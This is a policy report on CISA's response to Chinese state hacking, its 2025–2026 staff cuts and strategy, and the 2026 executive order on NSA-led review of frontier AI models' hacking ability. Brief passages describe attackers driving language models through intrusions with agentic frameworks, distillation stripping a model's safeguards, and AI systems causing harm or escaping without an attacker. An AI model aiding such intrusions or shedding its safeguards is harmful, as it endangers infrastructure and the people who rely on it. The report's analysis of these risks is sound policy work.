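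Lumen sent hundreds of notifications to victims over three years. The victims included government bodies, defense contractors, universities with military ties, and water, energy and transport organizations. The hackers most often targeted Hawaii, California and Texas, which have major military bases. They also exploited at least four zero-days in software that manages many machines at once, so a single break-in could give them control of a whole network. Horka cautioned that his team had not seen all of the group's activity. Not every victim ran critical infrastructure, so the number of notifications does not measure how many utilities China could disrupt.

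### Salt Typhoon and espionage through telephone companies

Salt Typhoon is a spying campaign. American officials say its hackers targeted nine telecommunications companies, including AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Lumen, and stole audio from phone calls and a large set of call records, according to CNA's *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*. Call records show who spoke to whom, when, and often roughly where they were.

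The main official account is NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), which 23 agencies from 13 countries released in August 2025. The agencies dated the activity to at least 2021 and said it only partly overlapped with what the security industry calls Salt Typhoon. They linked it to three named Chinese companies that supply China's military and its Ministry of State Security. FBI official Brett Leatherman told reporters that the hackers had reached about 80 countries and at least 200 American organizations.

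The hackers concentrated on the large routers that carry traffic within and between telephone and internet companies. They changed the routers' settings so they could get back in, and sometimes configured a router to send them a copy of its traffic. They could move from one company to its customers and partners over connections that both sides trusted.

The agencies had not seen the hackers use zero-days. The hackers were succeeding with publicly known flaws, including one that entered the CVE catalog in 2018, so the victims could have blocked some of the attacks by installing patches. But the agencies admitted they often did not know how the hackers had first got in. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that studied major incidents, was investigating Salt Typhoon when the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

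In August 2026, House investigators reported that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment, data center space and network connections in the United States, despite years of federal efforts to remove them. *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026) describes the report as bipartisan. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of the networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. Traffic can cross a network without the carrier's knowledge, so the route alone does not prove that the carrier helped the hackers.

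The published evidence on Salt Typhoon supports only espionage. Governments commonly spy on foreign communications, and the NSA does it on a large scale. Volt Typhoon is more alarming because an attack on a town's water supply could injure people who have nothing to do with either government. Officials often mention the two campaigns together, which can make it sound as if Chinese hackers had also prepared to shut down the telephone companies.

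### How CISA's account of China changed

CISA publicly blamed China for hacking before it disclosed either campaign. In June and October 2022, it joined the NSA and the FBI in publishing lists of known flaws that Chinese hackers were using. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Cyber Threat* catalogs these lists. A company could follow their advice regardless of who the hackers were. Over the next four years, CISA attributed more alarming purposes to China, and then a broader range of them.

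| Date | Occasion | What CISA and its partners said China was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Two lists of flaws | Exploiting devices that owners had not patched |
| May 2023 | First Volt Typhoon advisory | Stealing data and intellectual property, in the director's summary |
| February 2024 | Second Volt Typhoon advisory | Preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis |
| August 2025 | Salt Typhoon advisory | Tracking people's communications and movements worldwide |
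| September 2026 | Advisory on copying AI models | Threatening American leadership in AI |
| October 2026 | Advisory on the Chinese company Integrity Tech | Gaining access in order to disrupt infrastructure later |

Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, still emphasized theft when the agencies disclosed the Volt Typhoon activity in 2023, MeriTalk reported. In January 2024 she instead warned a House committee on competition with China that a crisis in Asia could disrupt Americans' pipelines, telephones, water and transport. She added that software makers had made the intruders' work easy by selling insecure products for decades. TechTarget's *CISA Volt Typhoon had access to some US targets for 5 years* noted that the advisory published a week later repeated the warning she and the FBI's director had given.

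Easterly used China to strengthen an argument CISA was already making. The agency's March 2024 fact sheet for executives, *PRC State-Sponsored Cyber Activity*, referred them to Secure by Design and CISA's general security goals. This was nearly the same advice as before, but the threat from China gave executives a more frightening reason to follow it.

CISA made the competition with China more explicit in a January 2025 report. The agency argued that the United States had invested far more in producing software than in understanding what it does, leaving the country vulnerable to competitors, most notably China. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, urged the government to close the gap "before other nations", according to CyberScoop.

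In September 2026 CISA applied the same language to AI. In NSA's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of taking billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models to train their own. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reported that Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said these campaigns "threaten to close the gap" with American companies.

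This was a new kind of warning for CISA because it did not involve a threat to services such as the water supply. The Chinese companies had mostly bought access, often through resellers that hid their location, and had broken the American developers' terms of use. The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities* summarizes the agencies' security concern that better Chinese models could improve China's military and its cyberattacks. Safety advocates might share another concern, raised in a White House memo in April. According to ASIS International, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that distillation lets foreign developers strip out a model's security protections. The Chinese embassy called the memo's accusations "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

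In October 2026 CISA again raised the threat to infrastructure in its allegations against Integrity Tech, a cybersecurity company that American agencies tie to the Chinese government. Butera said hackers affiliated with Beijing aimed to disrupt critical functions "at a future time of their choosing", according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat*.

### The case for caution and the case for speed

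People who accept this evidence can still disagree about what it means for AI. Some see it as a reason for caution. They argue that hackers who can go unnoticed in a utility for five years might do the same at an AI developer, so developers should protect their model weights before training more valuable ones. They also argue that because utilities are slow to repair their systems, developers should let defenders use a powerful model before releasing it to everyone.

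Officials acted on some of these concerns in the spring of 2026. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank executives to an urgent meeting about Claude Mythos, and the worry spread to other institutions, according to the Associated Press report in LatestLY's *Trump Pulls Back AI Order over Fears It Could Slow US Technology*. The White House then drafted an executive order that would have let developers voluntarily show the government their most capable models before release. CISA would also have supported a Treasury-led partnership to find flaws in critical infrastructure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026).

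Others conclude that the United States should develop AI faster. They argue that Chinese hackers are already inside American networks and will soon use AI to find flaws faster. American defenders will need better models than the hackers have, so anything that slows American developers helps the hackers. Representative Walkinshaw made a similar argument in May 2026 when he called for deploying the most advanced models before attackers could deploy theirs, but he was talking about how soon defenders get existing models and did not say that developers should build the next ones faster. Don Bacon, the Nebraska Republican who chairs a House subcommittee on cyber policy, joined him in asking for a larger CISA, MeriTalk reported.

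The two campaigns only partly support the case for speed. In 2024 the agencies' advice on Volt Typhoon was to install patches, use phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, keep logs and replace equipment that its makers no longer support, none of which requires a frontier model. Salt Typhoon's hackers were getting in through known flaws. Silent Train is better evidence for the case for speed, because its operators used zero-days, which the software makers might have found earlier with a strong model.

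But flaws must also be patched after they are found. Jeffrey Martin, a vice president at the security company Xint, wrote in June 2026 for Federal News Network that fewer than 1 percent of the vulnerabilities Mythos had discovered were fully patched. If he is right, a more capable model would mainly have added to the backlog of repairs, at least in the short run. His company sells tools for finding flaws, so he had no obvious reason to understate the value of finding more.

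The distillation advisory also weakens the case for speed. The NSA, CISA and the FBI claim that copying American models is the core of the six Chinese companies' AI development. If so, faster American releases would give those companies better models to copy and help the Chinese hackers who use their products. Supporters of speed could reply that copying takes time, so the United States would keep its lead, and that Chinese companies do their own research and would not stop if American companies paused. This second point is a good argument against a long pause by American companies alone, but a much weaker one against a few weeks of testing.

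### The postponed signing of May 2026

President Trump invited technology executives to the Oval Office to watch him sign the order on May 21, 2026, but called it off a few hours before. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026). He also mentioned jobs and said the order "could have been a blocker".

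*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and former Trump AI adviser David Sacks had pressed the president overnight to drop the draft order. Sacks reportedly dismissed it as something wanted by "doomers", a mocking term for people who fear AI will cause a catastrophe.

Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2. The largest change Lennett identified was a cut in the maximum time the government could have with a model before the developer gave it to other trusted partners, from 90 days to 30. The process was voluntary in both versions. The shorter period makes thorough testing harder, since the government's evaluators may need time to discover what a new model can do.

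There was also a defensive reason for a shorter wait. The trusted partners were to include organizations that protect critical infrastructure, so a bank or utility might have waited three months for a model that could find flaws in its systems. Trump did not give that reason or mention Chinese hackers. His recorded remarks were about the lead and the economy.

The postponement therefore shows that officials and executives will use competition with China to weaken a security measure, but it is poor evidence that CISA's warnings about Chinese hackers led them to do so. Fear of AI-assisted hacking had led to the order, and people who wanted to protect the American lead resisted it, as did companies that disliked oversight. Trump could have cited the lead over China even if CISA had published nothing about Volt Typhoon.

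### Whether CISA could leave China out

CISA sometimes describes dangers without naming a country. Its Directive 26-04, issued eight days after Trump signed the order, tells agencies to rank flaws by whether the vulnerable machine is exposed, whether attackers have already used the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* lists these criteria. An agency can apply all four without knowing which country the attacker is in. CISA cited AI's effect on the speed of attacks as a reason for the directive.

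Warnings about cyberattacks can press defenders to hurry without naming China. Walkinshaw spoke of "attackers" in general, and the Five Eyes agency heads warned in June 2026 about unnamed "adversaries" who were already using AI, but both wanted defenders to adopt AI quickly. The 2024 Volt Typhoon advisory names China throughout without creating that pressure. A utility that followed it would have replaced its old routers and kept better logs.

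The comparison officials make matters more than the name. CISA can judge its work on Volt Typhoon by whether the hackers are still in the networks, and an American utility can become safer without China becoming weaker. The distillation advisory, by contrast, is about the size of the American lead in AI. The United States can protect that lead by stopping others from copying its models, as the agencies recommend, or by moving faster, which developers who dislike safety testing will prefer.

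CISA has good reasons to name China when it is responsible. The manager of a small water company may assume that nobody would bother to hack it, but he has more reason to look for intruders if he learns that a foreign military might want to cut off the water to a nearby base. Emergency planners in Hawaii need to know that an attack would probably come during a crisis over Taiwan, when they would have other problems to handle. Details of the hackers' methods also help defenders search for them, and those details are harder to publish usefully if CISA doesn't say who the hackers are.

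Martin uses competition with China to argue for regulation that would slow down software companies. He describes the search for software flaws as an arms race and concludes that the government should require security testing of critical infrastructure software before anyone can use it, much as regulators test medical devices. He wants CISA to do this work.

A focus on China can also distract from American companies' own failures. In June 2022, two years before the Salt Typhoon intrusions became public, CISA received a report it had commissioned on American telephone networks. The report described "major structural vulnerabilities" that attackers could exploit from anywhere in the world, according to a Reuters article that CNA published in November 2026. The passages that Reuters quoted do not mention China. CISA kept the report from the public for four years, until a lawsuit led to its release.

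Senator Ron Wyden, who had pressed for the report's release, argued that publishing it earlier would have given Congress time to impose security standards on telephone companies before the hackers struck. Congress might not have acted, since legislators rarely respond to a technical report as strongly as to an attack, and they passed the incident reporting law only after Colonial Pipeline had shut down. But the telephone companies could have begun repairs in 2022 without knowing which country would exploit the weaknesses.

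## CISA after 2025: fewer staff and a more aggressive strategy

CISA's warnings about China grew more urgent while the agency was shrinking. In May 2026 it had roughly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, MeriTalk reported. That October it published a strategy in more combative language than before. Anyone who wants CISA as a long-term partner needs to know why it shrank and whether the new language means a move toward offense.

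### Staff, money and leaders

CISA lost staff through buyouts, early retirements and layoffs, according to *Trump's Cyber Strategy* from BISI, a British research institute. Estimates of the loss range from about a quarter to a third of the agency. They probably differ because some start from CISA's roughly 3,700 positions, not all of which were filled, and others from the number of people actually employed. Under the Department of Homeland Security's plan for the October 2025 government shutdown, only 889 of CISA's 2,540 employees would keep working.

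For fiscal 2026 the White House proposed cutting CISA's budget by nearly $500 million and its workforce to around 2,600 positions. In June 2025 House appropriators proposed a cut of about $135 million instead. By then most of the 1,000 departing employees had already left, so the agency was close to the size the president wanted before Congress had voted on his proposal.

*Why it's time for the US to go on offense in cyberspace*, an opinion article in CyberScoop, defended a proposal to invest $1 billion in offensive capabilities as a military imperative. That sum is not directly comparable to CISA's cut, because it was a single investment and the cut was to an annual budget, but the two show that offense was the higher priority.

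CISA has since begun to rebuild. In June 2026, its acting director, Nick Andersen, described progress on hiring (Federal News Network, *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD*, 2026). Four months later, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) still called the agency "beleaguered".

Since January 2025 CISA has had three acting directors and no confirmed one. Bridget Bean was followed by Madhu Gottumukkala, who BISI notes had uploaded sensitive files to ChatGPT. The department moved him to another job on February 27, 2026, and Andersen, who was running the cybersecurity division, replaced him. Trump's first nominee, Sean Plankey, never got a vote in the full Senate. Ron Wyden, one of the senators blocking him, wanted CISA to release its 2022 report on telephone networks. The next nominee, Michael LoSapio, was still answering senators' questions in November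 2026.

An acting director can sign orders and publish strategies, but has a harder time getting cabinet officials' time and less reason to start five-year projects.

Some programs ended too, including those for election security and for cyber defense education and training, according to BISI. In September 2025 CISA stopped funding a center that had sent free threat warnings to thousands of state and local governments, and the center began charging for membership. A large state can afford the fee more easily than a rural county can.

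CISA nearly lost the CVE catalog of software flaws in 2025. On April 15, MITRE, which runs the catalog, warned that its federal contract would end the next day. CISA extended the contract overnight for 11 months, and later said the problem had been contract administration, not a lack of money. Several members of the catalog's board announced a foundation that could take it over. CISA then published a plan to improve the records, which it described as a move from a "Growth Era" to a "Quality Era". MITRE still runs the program.

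### The quarrel over elections and speech

Trump's dispute with CISA dates from the 2020 election. The agency had been helping states protect voting systems, and it ran a web page called Rumor Control that corrected false claims about how votes are counted. On November 12, CISA joined other federal, state and local election officials in calling the election the most secure in American history. Five days later, Trump, who was claiming that fraud had cost him victory, fired Christopher Krebs, the agency's first director.

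Republicans also objected to a practice called switchboarding. Local officials could report a false post, such as one giving the wrong date for voting, to CISA, which forwarded it to the social media company. CISA answered that the companies made their own decisions, and it had stopped the practice by the 2022 election. Critics replied that companies would find it hard to treat a request from the Department of Homeland Security as optional.

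In 2023 a federal appeals court found that CISA had probably violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 2024 because the plaintiffs had not shown that they had standing to sue, so it did not decide whether officials had acted lawfully.

In February 2025 CISA put election security staff on leave. In its budget proposal that spring, the White House accused the agency of having been a hub for censorship. In April Trump ordered an investigation of Krebs and a review of CISA's conduct over the previous six years.

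The administration has also given a reason unrelated to the election. MeriTalk reported that in the autumn of 2025 Andersen, then new to the agency, told an audience that its scope had been "constantly, ever-increasing" because officials handed it every new problem. He wanted an overburdened workforce to concentrate on federal networks, critical infrastructure and secure-by-design products.

Andersen's complaint has some merit. An agency responsible for elections, chemical plants, school safety and emergency radios may do none of them well. That would justify dropping some tasks and moving their staff to the others, but the administration also cut staff. Critics say many of the cuts fell on areas that CISA's new strategy treats as priorities (Starks, 2026, *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years*).

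The objections come from both parties. Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, told the May 2026 forum that the administration had weakened CISA without realizing what it contributes to defense, and blamed "hyper-partisanship". Representative James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, thought someone had weakened the agency on purpose.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board was meant to investigate hacking the way the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. President Biden created it in his executive order of May 2021, and CISA managed and paid for it. About 15 officials and private experts served on it part-time. They studied major incidents and published what had gone wrong, but could not punish anyone or compel anyone to give evidence.

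Its best-known report, published in April 2024, examined a breach of Microsoft's email service. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary, the American ambassador in Beijing and Bacon.

When someone logs in to Microsoft's email, the company issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The hackers had obtained a signing key from 2016, which let them forge tokens. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a mistake in Microsoft's software let the forged tokens open government mailboxes too. The State Department noticed because it had paid for more detailed activity logs and had written its own alert for unusual access. Customers with the basic product had no such logs, which is why CISA's Secure by Design pledge later asked companies to include them.

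The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. It also got the company to correct its September 2023 statement that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. Microsoft told the board in November that it had found no evidence for this, but it corrected the statement publicly only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

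The board was able to find out a lot without subpoena power. Microsoft cooperated, and in June 2024 its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every failing in the report. Microsoft also tied part of its executives' pay to security. The report was one of several pressures on the company, which had announced a security program in November 2023 and then suffered another embarrassing intrusion, this time by Russian hackers.

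Microsoft's cooperation may not be typical, because the company sells heavily to the federal government and would have looked bad if it had refused to answer. A smaller company, or one with no government customers, might have declined. Even with Microsoft's help, the board never learned how the hackers obtained the key.

The board had other weaknesses. Biden's order told it to begin with the SolarWinds intrusion, but it reviewed a different incident. Some members worked for competitors of companies the board might investigate, so Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, stood in for a deputy chair from Google for the Microsoft review.

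On January 20, 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, the acting secretary of homeland security ended the membership of all the department's advisory committees, citing the misuse of resources. His letter did not criticize the Cyber Safety Review Board in particular. The board's members were partway through their review of Salt Typhoon, which they never published.

The Biden administration had asked Congress in 2023 to put the board into law and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress had not. Because the board rested on an executive order, a letter was enough to dismiss its members. Advocates of a similar body to investigate AI accidents would need a statute for it to survive a change of president.

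### CISA 2030

*CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail* appeared on October 26, 2026. The ten-page document has a foreword by Andersen and groups 12 objectives under the three verbs of its title. ExecutiveGov quotes Andersen as writing that CISA was moving from passive defense to a stance that "actively eliminates adversarial footholds in defense-critical infrastructure" before anyone can use them as weapons.

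A foothold is the access an intruder has gained to a victim's network, such as a stolen administrator's password or an altered router setting. Suppose Chinese hackers have a foothold inside a water company next to a naval base in Hawaii. They reach it through a hacked home router in Ohio and control the router from a server they rent abroad. The government could interfere with them at the water company, the router or the server.

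- At the water company, CISA can help find the intruders, change the passwords and replace the equipment, if the company invites it in.
- The FBI can remove the hackers' software from the router in Ohio with a court's permission.
- Disabling the server abroad is an offensive operation, and Cyber Command is the usual body to carry it out.

Andersen's sentence describes the work at the water company, because the footholds he mentions are in the infrastructure that CISA protects. Elsewhere in the foreword he writes that when intruders gain a foothold, the agency must "evict them decisively", which implies removing them from the defenders' own systems. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* (2026) likewise describes the strategy as a plan to seek out and remove footholds before adversaries exploit them. The 12 objectives concern the defenders' own equipment,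 intelligence, communications and planning.

The wording is also less new than it sounds. CISA (2023) used some of it in the previous strategic plan, under a different president.

| | 2023 plan | CISA 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Pillars | Address immediate threats; harden the terrain; drive security at scale | Defend; harden; prevail |
| On intruders | More "ability to disrupt" threats and campaigns | "identify, disrupt, and eliminate adversarial access" |
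| On working with others | "execute joint cyber defense operations" | Integrate the cyber defenses of government, industry and allies |

Starks concluded that the document "largely reaffirms existing roles". A strategy also cannot expand an agency's legal powers, so if the water company's manager ignores CISA's call, an aggressive stance does not remove the foothold.

CISA plans to work more closely with the intelligence agencies to turn intelligence into operations faster. In *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November that new guidance to staff used terms familiar from military and intelligence planning. An agency that adopts its military partners' language and ways of working may come to share their view of what information is for. A company worried about who sees its reports has reason to watch for that, even though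 CISA has not gained any power to attack.

The clearer change is that CISA promises in its strategy to "deprioritize threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. All-hazards planning prepares for the loss of a service from any cause, such as a flood, a worn-out pump, a careless employee or a hacker. CISA will concentrate instead on infrastructure whose loss would do the most damage, and on the adversaries who might cause it.

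With fewer staff, CISA is sensible to set priorities, but some of its best current advice still covers every hazard. In May 2026 it launched CI Fortify, which urges operators to practice running their plants while disconnected from suppliers, telephone networks and office computers, and to rehearse recovery. *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Collins, 2026) reported that CISA recommended the same measures for natural disasters and routine failures.

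The shift matters to people worried about misalignment because an AI system could cause harm with no attacker behind it. The old approach clearly covered such hazards. Under the new one, their priority would have to depend on how much damage they could do, which a consequence-based ranking might allow.

The strategy gives CISA a leading role in securing "super intelligence", but federal agencies have used that phrase for ordinary AI since Trump's September order. According to The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026), a digest of other outlets' reporting, Utility Dive judged that the strategy gives little attention to emerging technologies such as AI.

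### The March and August policies on offense

CISA 2030 carries out President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America, published in March 2026. The strategy calls for using every government tool against foreign hackers, including offensive cyber operations, law enforcement and sanctions, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). In August Trump announced that federal law enforcement agencies could work with private companies on offensive strikes against foreign hackers who target the United States.

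Supporters of the more aggressive strategy argue that hackers keep attacking because they face almost no consequences. The House subcommittee that oversees CISA held a hearing on the idea in January 2026, titled "Defense through Offense", where Frank Cilluffo discussed how to deter and disrupt foreign attacks (*Testimony of Frank Cilluffo*, 2026). *U.S. Cyber Capabilities to Deter and Disrupt Malign Foreign Activity*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes American defenses as "unacceptably weak" and deterrence as absent. It recommends treating attacks by foreign states as a type of warfare. But it also calls for considerable spending on systems that can recover from failure, which is the kind of work CISA does, so even the argument for offense does not support shrinking CISA.

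There is reason to doubt how much a strike on hackers' networks achieves, because Volt Typhoon was already building a new relay network when the FBI broke up its old one. Strikes can also hit bystanders, since the relays are often home routers whose owners know nothing about the hackers.

The August policy does not apply to CISA directly, because CISA is not a law enforcement agency. The policy could still affect CISA through its company partners. A security company might help the water company in Hawaii, share what it found with CISA, and then use the same information in an attack, working with the FBI to disable the hackers' server.

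John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, described active defense as looking for opportunities "outside of the castle walls" in an article that longform.social reposted before the August announcement. CISA still works inside defended networks, but more of the people it works with now operate outside them. An AI developer that joins CISA's planning meetings can no longer assume that the other companies there do only defensive work.

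### The alert of November 30

CISA's day-to-day work has changed much less than its language. On November 30, 2026, it warned that attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that directs large language models through the stages of a break-in. According to MeriTalk, CISA had responded to many incidents involving these frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organizations. The frameworks it identified include PentAGI, HexStrike and ARTEX, which the FBI had warned about on November 13.

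An attacker who once tried stolen passwords on one county's network can now use software to try them on 300 counties' networks at once and look for other weaknesses where the passwords fail. CISA found that the tools increased the speed and scale of attacks but did not change attackers' techniques or the flaws they exploited. Its advice was therefore mostly familiar, such as patching the riskiest flaws first, but it also told organizations to decide in advance who may shut a system down.

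That decision matters more than it used to. Elastic, a security company that sells automated defense tools and so benefits from such figures, found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. A county whose technician must reach a supervisor before disconnecting a server will usually be too late.

The alert is useful because few other bodies see incidents across federal agencies, small towns and utilities. But CISA did not publish how many incidents it had handled or which agencies the attackers had hit, so outsiders cannot tell whether there were a few cases or many. The advice that MeriTalk reported is also only for potential victims, not for the companies whose models power these tools.

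If CISA is right about the speed and scale of attacks, each attacker can now reach more victims, and more victims will ask for help from an agency that has lost at least a quarter of its staff. Software can sort alerts, but people still have to talk to county officials, visit plants and decide what to shut down.

### Depending on an agency that can shrink

After January 2025, CISA kept mostly what Congress had written into law, including its name, its duties, and its powers to give orders to civilian agencies and subpoena internet providers. The parts that disappeared or weakened had depended on an executive order, a contract or particular people. The review board's members lost their seats in a day. By May 2025, an advocate who had spent 2024 getting to know the director and the leaders of Secure by Design would have had to build new relationships.

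CISA still has a legal duty to help owners of critical infrastructure, but it now has fewer advisers to send.

CISA lost much of its Republican support over a small part of its election work, forwarding complaints about social media posts, which had little to do with hacking. Asking CISA to judge what AI systems should be allowed to say would draw it back into a similar dispute. Requests about stolen model weights or escaped AI agents are further from that dispute, and Bacon's defense of the agency suggests that some Republicans would support them.

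A developer can also reduce its dependence on CISA. When the CVE contract nearly ended, the catalog's users were alarmed partly because they had no substitute ready. The proposed foundation was meant to provide one. A company that reports flaws to CISA can keep its own contacts with software makers, so that its warnings still get read if a contract is canceled or a post in Washington is unfilled.

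CISA must begin reviewing its services by December 25, 2026, and produce a plan for carrying out its strategy by late April 2027. The strategy does not identify which services will get fewer resources, according to The Vanguard USA's digest, which cites Nextgov. Until the plan appears, an AI developer deciding whether to build its incident procedures around CISA cannot know which of the agency's offices will still be available to respond.

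## The 2026 executive order and who examines frontier models

In April 2026, while CISA was still short of staff, Anthropic introduced an AI model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. President Trump responded in June with Executive Order 14409. The order gives CISA new work protecting civilian networks, but the director of the NSA decides which models are skilled enough at hacking to need special handling.

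### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

The model, Claude Mythos Preview, identified thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. That figure probably comes from Anthropic, but Microsoft's internal records also show that Mythos found serious bugs in SharePoint. Anthropic first offered the model to selected organizations through Project Glasswing instead of putting it on general sale.

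Early access helps because repairs take time. Suppose a model can find 100 serious flaws in a web browser, and the browser's maker can fix 20 a week. With five weeks of early access, the maker can fix them all before anyone else has the model. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can still look for 80 flaws after the first week. But Glasswing depended on Anthropic's choice to wait, and a competitor with a similar model could have released it right away.

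Officials who had resisted AI safety rules began to reconsider. In late April, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director met technology companies and trade groups to discuss Mythos and similar models, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI that federal, state and local governments use. Claw Times, citing Bloomberg, reported that the NSA was comparing Mythos with its own tools for finding flaws.

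In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government evaluate their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. Biometric Update, citing Reuters, reported that Meta was the only major American developer without such an agreement. Officials were not blocking releases, although their reviews could affect the timing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

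The agencies disagreed about who should do the testing. The Commerce Department already had an evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but the plans for the order appeared to favor the intelligence agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that an early draft would have made the review compulsory. The order Trump signed on June 2, after the delay over China, made the review voluntary.

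### What the order asks of each agency

The text of the order, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), divides the work as follows.

| Task | Deadline | Who leads | Who advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directives and tools for civilian defenders | 30 days | CISA, for the secretary of homeland security | Office of Management and Budget, national security adviser, national cyber director |
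| Clearinghouse for software flaws | 30 days | Treasury | National cyber director, NSA, CISA |
| Classified test of models' hacking ability | 60 days | Treasury, NSA and CISA | White House officials, NIST |
| Voluntary early access to models | 60 days | Treasury, NSA and CISA | White House officials, NIST |
| Determining what counts as a covered frontier model | None of its own | Director of the NSA | National cyber director, president's science adviser, director of CISA, other Department of War officials |

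CISA must speed up the defense of civilian federal networks, expand programs that offer AI-enabled defensive tools, and help others get such tools, including state and local authorities and operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". Where appropriate, CISA may also help them get covered frontier models.

The order provides no new money for this. It directs the Office of Management and Budget to look for existing grants that could pay for AI tools to detect flaws, and the government's personnel office to widen a hiring program for cybersecurity specialists. A rural hospital with two technicians might get a powerful model from CISA, discover 300 flaws in its equipment and lack the staff to fix them.

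Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building counts as covered. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The partners may get the model well before the public does. For example, a developer could give a finished model to the government on September 1, to banks and software makers on October 1, and to everyone else in November.

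The order's section on frontier models says that officials may not read it as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limit applies only to that section and does not affect powers under other laws. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that in the eight weeks after the signing, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold) reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its newest model. A developer that refuses the voluntary review therefore has no guarantee that the government will not interfere with its release.

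### Why the NSA decides

CISA helps design the test, so it can influence what the test measures. The director of the NSA makes the decision and must consult the director of CISA, but doesn't need CISA's agreement. The order's wording leaves some doubt about whether the NSA director only sets the threshold or also decides which models cross it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu reads it as giving the NSA director both powers.

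Trump gave no reason in the order for choosing the NSA, but there are good reasons for the choice. Its staff break into well-defended systems, so they should be good at judging whether a model would help someone else do it. They also know of unpublished flaws, which make good test questions because a model cannot have seen the answers in training. Keeping the test secret also helps, since a developer that could see it might train its model to score just below the threshold. CISA was short of staff and would have struggled to build such a test alone.

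*The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, a Semafor column, gives another reason. It argues that the real use of the process is to give the government a head start on what is coming, which could help with both offensive and defensive operations. Critics of the order could make this their main objection, since the NSA would judge a model's ability to hack, use that ability to protect military networks, and perhaps use it against foreign networks.

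The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026). Defense One (2026) covered both the NSA's work on the order and the growing use of AI in American spy offices.

Suppose a developer lends the NSA a new model for 30 days, and during the test the model finds an unknown flaw in a popular phone. The NSA has now measured the model's skill and gained a way into millions of phones. The flaw should go through the equities process, but the defenders could lose the vote. The order makes access subject to "use" restrictions as well as confidentiality, so the developer could try to prevent this in advance by insisting that the NSA use the model only for evaluation and report every flaw to the software's maker. Outsiders can't tell whether any developer has asked for such terms.

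The conflict could also affect the threshold, because an agency that wants to see every model has a reason to set it low. But a designation does not require the developer to hand over the model, and the NSA can buy access like any other customer once the model is on sale. The benefit of early access is mostly that the NSA sees the model 30 days sooner.

Another critic, Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, objects that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). Koopman is right that a developer can decline the review but not the label. The order attaches no legal duty to the label, though, so the harm would come from how others treat it. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects that voluntary arrangements with many participants may become a standard that courts, customers and officials expect everyone to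 meet. It also warns that foreign developers may not want to submit models to an American spy agency.

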